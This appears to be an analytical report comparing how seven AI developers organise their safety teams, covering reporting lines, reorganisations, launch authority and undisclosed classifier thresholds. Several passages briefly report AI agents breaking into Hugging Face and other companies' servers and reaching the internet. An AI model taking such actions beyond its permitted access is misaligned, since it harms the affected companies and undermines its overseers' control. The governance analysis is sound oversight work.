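An engineer deciding whether to pause a training run may choose differently if the head of research sets their pay. Companies are more willing to publish their launch rules than their organisation charts, so much of what outsiders know about reporting lines comes from leaked memos. The table lists the teams closest to the safety layers at seven developers.

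| Company | Team | Reporting line | Latest known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety systems, including work on catastrophic risks | Head of safety, then the vice president of research and safety, then the chief research officer | Joined research in July 2026 |
| Google | AI responsibility team, about 90 people | Global affairs | Left Google DeepMind from September 2026 |
| Google | Trust and Safety | A central team outside DeepMind | Had absorbed other responsibility teams by April 2024 |
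| Anthropic | Safeguards | Unclear | Gained staff from other teams before the June 2026 launch of Fable 5 |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI | Legal and corporate affairs | Outlasted an ethics team that Microsoft cut in 2023 |
| Meta | Risk organisation | Unclear above its head, Michel Protti | Lost more than 100 jobs in October 2025, then extended AI reviews to most risks |
| xAI | No separate department known | One co-founder led both research and safety | That co-founder left in February 2026 |
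| Alibaba | Qwen, which builds both models and classifiers | Unclear | Released its own classifiers in September 2025 |

### OpenAI moves safety into research

In early 2025 OpenAI divided safety work among several groups, according to an update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). A preparedness team forecast catastrophic risks, and research teams worked on making models safe and reliable. Platform safety teams wrote the usage policies, monitored live traffic, took action against users and passed what they learned to the other teams. The platform teams clearly held the first of the eight parts of ownership, writing the policy.

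Few of OpenAI's safety teams have lasted long. In July 2023 the company created Superalignment, a team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI then had. The team did not control how that computing power was allocated, and Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources, that it never received the promised amount. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

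Later that year, OpenAI dissolved a team that advised on how ready the company and the world were for more powerful AI. It also gave Aleksander Mądry, who had set up the preparedness team, a different research job, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. In early 2026, it broke up a seven-person mission alignment team, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team promoted the company's stated mission, so disbanding it probably made little direct difference to any classifier.

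A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025 that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal had by then led the Safety Advisory Group for two months and was in practice running all the governance work. OpenAI hadn't announced the change.

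The largest change came in July 2026, when Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo seen by WIRED that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who already led alignment and was a vice president of research, took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving after two years in the job, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the commentary newsletter aidatumpoint.

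Chen's reason was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which increased the demands on safety staff. This is a fair argument for placing safety engineers close to the people who build the models, since an engineer who hears about a model late has less time to train a probe for it. It is also an argument for giving that engineer a manager with no stake in the release date, because a faster schedule leaves less time to deal with an inconvenient test result.

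Under the new arrangement, a disagreement between Jain's staff and a model-building team would go first to a research executive. This falls short of managerial independence as IEEE defines it, though disagreements could still be raised through the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It is unclear whether the staff who enforce usage policies moved with the people who build and test safeguards.

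### What happened to the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and assigned subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. The timing attracted attention because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier in July.

On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for inaccurate information and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), The Next Web kept its original article below the denial,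 acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

The accounts agree that different leaders handle different kinds of risk, and that Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February, no longer leads the Preparedness team. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. The accounts disagree about whether the team still exists, and so about whether the July change was a reorganisation or only a change of leader. Part of the disagreement may be over wording, because a company can divide a team's subjects among several people and keep using the team's name.

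Who can see all the risks together matters more than what a safety layer is called. A model might fall slightly below the danger level in both hacking and self-improvement, yet be more worrying than either result suggests because it could use one ability to extend the other. The Next Web originally reported that no single team now had a view of all the risks. According to OpenAI, Jain would have that view while also running the rest of the safety systems organisation.

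Another concern in the same article was that senior people in the teams shipping the product now made the decisions about dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's statement, the people who make those decisions work under the head of safety instead. But the head of safety has reported to research since July, so even by the company's account they are only a few reporting steps from the model builders' management.

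The head of preparedness has the right to propose changes to OpenAI's governance framework. The August statement did not name a successor to Scandinaro, so it is unclear who now holds that right.

OpenAI continued to assess its models' risks after the supposed dissolution. Within weeks, on September 1, it announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the company's most serious rating. It's unclear how much of that assessment staff had finished before July.

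The turnover is less disputed. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) noted that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left after less than a year, following Heidecke and others. When experienced people leave, a safeguards team can lose informal knowledge, such as which researcher will share an early version of a model, even if the team's place on the organisation chart doesn't change.

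### Google's two moves

Google has moved its responsibility staff towards its model builders and then away from them. Before either move, a small team called Responsible Innovation, part of a compliance office in global affairs, checked internal projects against the company's AI principles. In early 2024 the team lost its leader and Google began to restructure it, according to WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form.

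That April, Pichai moved the research division's Responsible AI teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to the people who build the models. Other responsibility teams had recently moved the other way, into Google's central Trust and Safety group.

In August 2026 Google told about 90 people in DeepMind's AI responsibility team that they would move to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) credits the news to Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who had reviewed the internal email. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users.

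Google's stated reason was again closeness, this time to other safety staff. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen their ability to inform the safety of models and products. Some staff expected the reverse. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, they feared they would know less about what Gemini's developers were doing and so be unable to ask the right research questions. They also thought the move would compromise their independence. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports a concern about spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

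People can feel less independent after leaving the organisation whose models they test if their new managers also have a strong interest in the findings. The responsibility team's managers at DeepMind also had models to launch, and its managers in global affairs have governments to persuade. If a test found that a new Gemini model gave useful help with a nerve agent, a DeepMind executive might worry about the launch date and a policy executive about a hearing in Congress, and either could prefer a milder report. But the policy executive might also push harder for a fix, because a scandal would make lobbying more difficult.

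Distance also affects parts of the team differently. People who study the psychological effects of chatbots need access to users and conversations, and much of that access comes after release. Those who test for weapons risks need an unreleased model, preferably a version that was never trained to refuse, and people who can explain its odd behaviour. These testers probably have more to lose from the move. Whichever division employs them, Google could protect them with a written right to early access, like the plans NASA's verifiers agree with each project, and a guarantee that their reports reach the board without a policy executive's approval.

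DeepMind was becoming less separate from Google at the same time. In August, Demis Hassabis stopped running the lab and moved to an advisory and strategic role. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* describes Koray Kavukcuoglu as leading DeepMind while remaining Google's chief AI architect. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the lab was losing some independence from its parent company, though one called this a "small step" in an existing trend. The departing responsibility staff were therefore leaving a lab that may have been growing less able to resist commercial pressure.

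Google had already divided decisions about releases. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, DeepMind's own Launch Review forum approves new models, while central expert reviews and other forums cover the many applications built on them. A product team that adds Gemini to an app therefore faces reviewers from elsewhere in the company, but the forum that approves Gemini belongs to the organisation that builds it. A council of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members advises on long-term risks but doesn't decide individual launches. The report also mentions safety filters outside the models and more than 350 exercises by a content red team in 2025, but doesn't identify who may change a filter's threshold.

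### Anthropic's Safeguards organisation

Anthropic comes closest to having a single named team in charge of its safety layers. In August 2025 it described its Safeguards team as a mix of policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering staff. The team writes the usage policy, tests models, builds and runs classifiers, and investigates abuse. It also works with the people who fine-tune Claude on how Claude should respond to sensitive requests.

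A Safeguards Research Team developed the constitutional classifiers. Mrinank Sharma, the first author of the 2025 paper on them, led the team until he resigned in February 2026. Blueprint for Free Speech reports that he warned AI is evolving faster than humans can control it. Outsiders can infer little from his departure about how much influence the team had, since he could have left over the direction of the whole field.

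Safeguards makes or shapes decisions outside model building, such as the wording of the usage policy, the classifiers' training data, and action against abusive accounts. The builders choose what goes into Claude's training, and they control the schedule and the model versions that Safeguards needs for its tests.

Launch decisions on the most dangerous models go to people above both the safety teams and the teams that build the models. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force when Claude Opus 4 launched in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The officer also received reports of possible violations and oversaw whether the work had enough resources.

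In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Kaplan could understand the evidence and had the rank to make people listen, which Ellul and Yerramilli's study of banks suggests is valuable. But he also had a senior role in the research whose results he was approving. Under the three lines scheme, someone in that position is part of first-line management, not an independent risk officer like a bank's, however conscientious they are.

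Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The third version relies more on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and less on a promise to hold back unilaterally if its safeguards fall short. The change gives outsiders better information for criticizing the company, but it also gives the company's leaders more discretion when a safeguards team asks them to wait.

### The parts that companies leave blank

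Set against the eight parts of ownership, the public record for the three companies has gaps in similar places:

| Part | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | Platform safety teams in 2025; current team unclear | Written with internal and external experts; team unclear | Safeguards |
| Building | Team unclear | DeepMind staff developed probes for Gemini; owner of other filters unclear | Safeguards and its research team |
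| Setting the threshold | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Releasing | Leadership decides on safeguards against severe harm; routine updates unclear | DeepMind's forum for models, central reviews for products; routine updates unclear | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer for major launches in 2025; routine updates unclear |
| Testing | Internal leaders for each risk, plus outside assessors | Responsibility staff, red-teamers and outside evaluators | Safeguards staff, red-teamers and government institutes |
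| Disabling | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Funding | Not public; research leaders probably have a large say | Not public | Company leadership, which can transfer staff |
| Answering for failures | Response teams under an incident plan; team unclear | Not public | The company as a whole; individual or team unclear |

All three companies publish a fair amount about testing, but much less about classifier thresholds and who can switch off a safety layer. Commercial pressure can affect both without any change in written policy. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the exact threshold could help an attacker, and if the engineer who can switch off a classifier were named, someone could try to bribe or deceive them. But a company could publish the rule without naming the engineer, for instance that nobody judged on revenue may disable a layer alone.

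OpenAI's incident plan has a similar gap. The public framework describes procedures for judging an incident's severity, informing the appropriate teams, finding the cause and reporting to authorities where the law requires it, but it doesn't identify the executive who must explain why a safety layer failed. Naming that executive would be more informative than giving more detail about the company's structure, because OpenAI assembles response teams from several departments.

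### Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Alibaba

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI is part of the company's legal and corporate affairs group and sets company-wide rules, while engineering groups build the products and much of the safety technology. A red team separate from the product groups tests high-risk systems. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework for frontier models, executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final deployment decision. In March 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had worked with product designers, but kept the central office. This is some evidence against the idea that safety staff have the most job security when they work beside the builders, although one round of layoffs is too little to support a general rule. Microsoft has published little about who sets each filter's default threshold, though customers can adjust some settings.

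The people who built Meta's Llama models also built its Llama Guard classifiers. The company broke up its central Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI. Meta's risk organisation handles product reviews, which the company has largely automated. Messages disclosed in New Mexico's lawsuit suggest that in 2024 child-safety staff did not control whether chatbots were released or turned off. Meta reorganised its AI work as Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and it is unclear who controls those decisions for its newest models.

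xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 provides for owners who are responsible for particular risks, a sensible start on the eighth part. It leaves the distribution of the other parts mostly unclear, and the published system prompts don't show who can approve an edit or switch off a classifier. The company has no safety department that outsiders know of, in keeping with Elon Musk's objection to large separate ones.

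The Qwen team at Alibaba, which develops one of the leading Chinese families of models, built its own safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard. One type judges complete prompts and answers, and another checks an answer as a model writes it. Both can label text safe, controversial or unsafe, and an operator can decide how strictly to treat controversial text. The team that builds the models therefore also builds the safety layer, but whoever deploys it controls part of the policy and can run their own tests. Qwen3Guard is built from Qwen3 models, so it may share blind spots with a Qwen model that it guards. Chinese rules on generative AI make the company that provides a service responsible for the content the service produces, but they don't specify which Alibaba team sets the threshold for its own chatbot.

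### Whether structure explains results

OpenAI had a reorganisation, a serious incident and a pause within about two months in the summer of 2026, but these events are weak evidence about where safety teams should sit. Moving safety into research in July can't have caused the original problem, because an internal team had already seen an agent reaching the internet in May. The pause and the wider monitoring came in August. The new structure could have led to both, but embarrassment over the Hugging Face break-in explains them at least as well.

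Other companies had trouble under different arrangements. The advocacy group Blueprint for Free Speech reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all broke into other companies' servers in July. Its summary is only one sentence long, and the incidents may have differed greatly in seriousness. Still, the report makes it difficult to argue that any one way of arranging safety teams had solved the problem.

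The number of companies is too small for a statistical answer. Imagine eight developers, four with separate safeguards teams and four without, and suppose that four of the eight have a serious incident. If structure made no difference, all four incidents would fall on the companies without separate teams by luck once in 70 times. That would be fairly persuasive. With one exception, it no longer would be, because the chance of at least three of the four falling on that group is

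$$\frac{\binom{4}{4}\binom{4}{0}+\binom{4}{3}\binom{4}{1}}{\binom{8}{4}}=\frac{1+16}{70}\approx 24\%$$

Real companies also differ in how capable their models are, how many people use them and how openly they report incidents. As with the banks, a company's caution could produce both a strong safeguards team and fewer incidents.

Reorganisations leave less time to measure the results of any one structure. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months and its mission alignment team about sixteen. With a major model released roughly every 110 days, such a team would see three or four launches before the company reorganised again. Some of those models would have begun training under the previous structure, and some of their harmful effects would appear only under the next one.

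Press coverage favours conflicts over quiet successes, as it did with trust-and-safety teams. OpenAI also gets much more coverage than Alibaba, so a count of reported problems would partly measure how many journalists have sources at each company. The Preparedness dispute shows that even prominent reports may not be settled, and that a company's denial may not fully describe what changed.

Public ratings avoid some of these problems by applying the same questions to every company. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 safety index gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same overall grade, C+, although they divided safety work differently. Its graders rely heavily on published policies and companies' answers to a survey. A company can therefore earn credit for a written launch-approval rule even if its managers routinely work around it, and may do badly if it has good habits but few documents.

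A company could produce better evidence by recording, for each classifier release, who proposed the threshold, who objected, what changed and how many misses and false positives followed. An outside researcher could then compare releases before and after a reorganisation, or compare two products with different owners. The embedded assessors at OpenAI might see parts of such a record, but none of the four is assigned to compare team structures.
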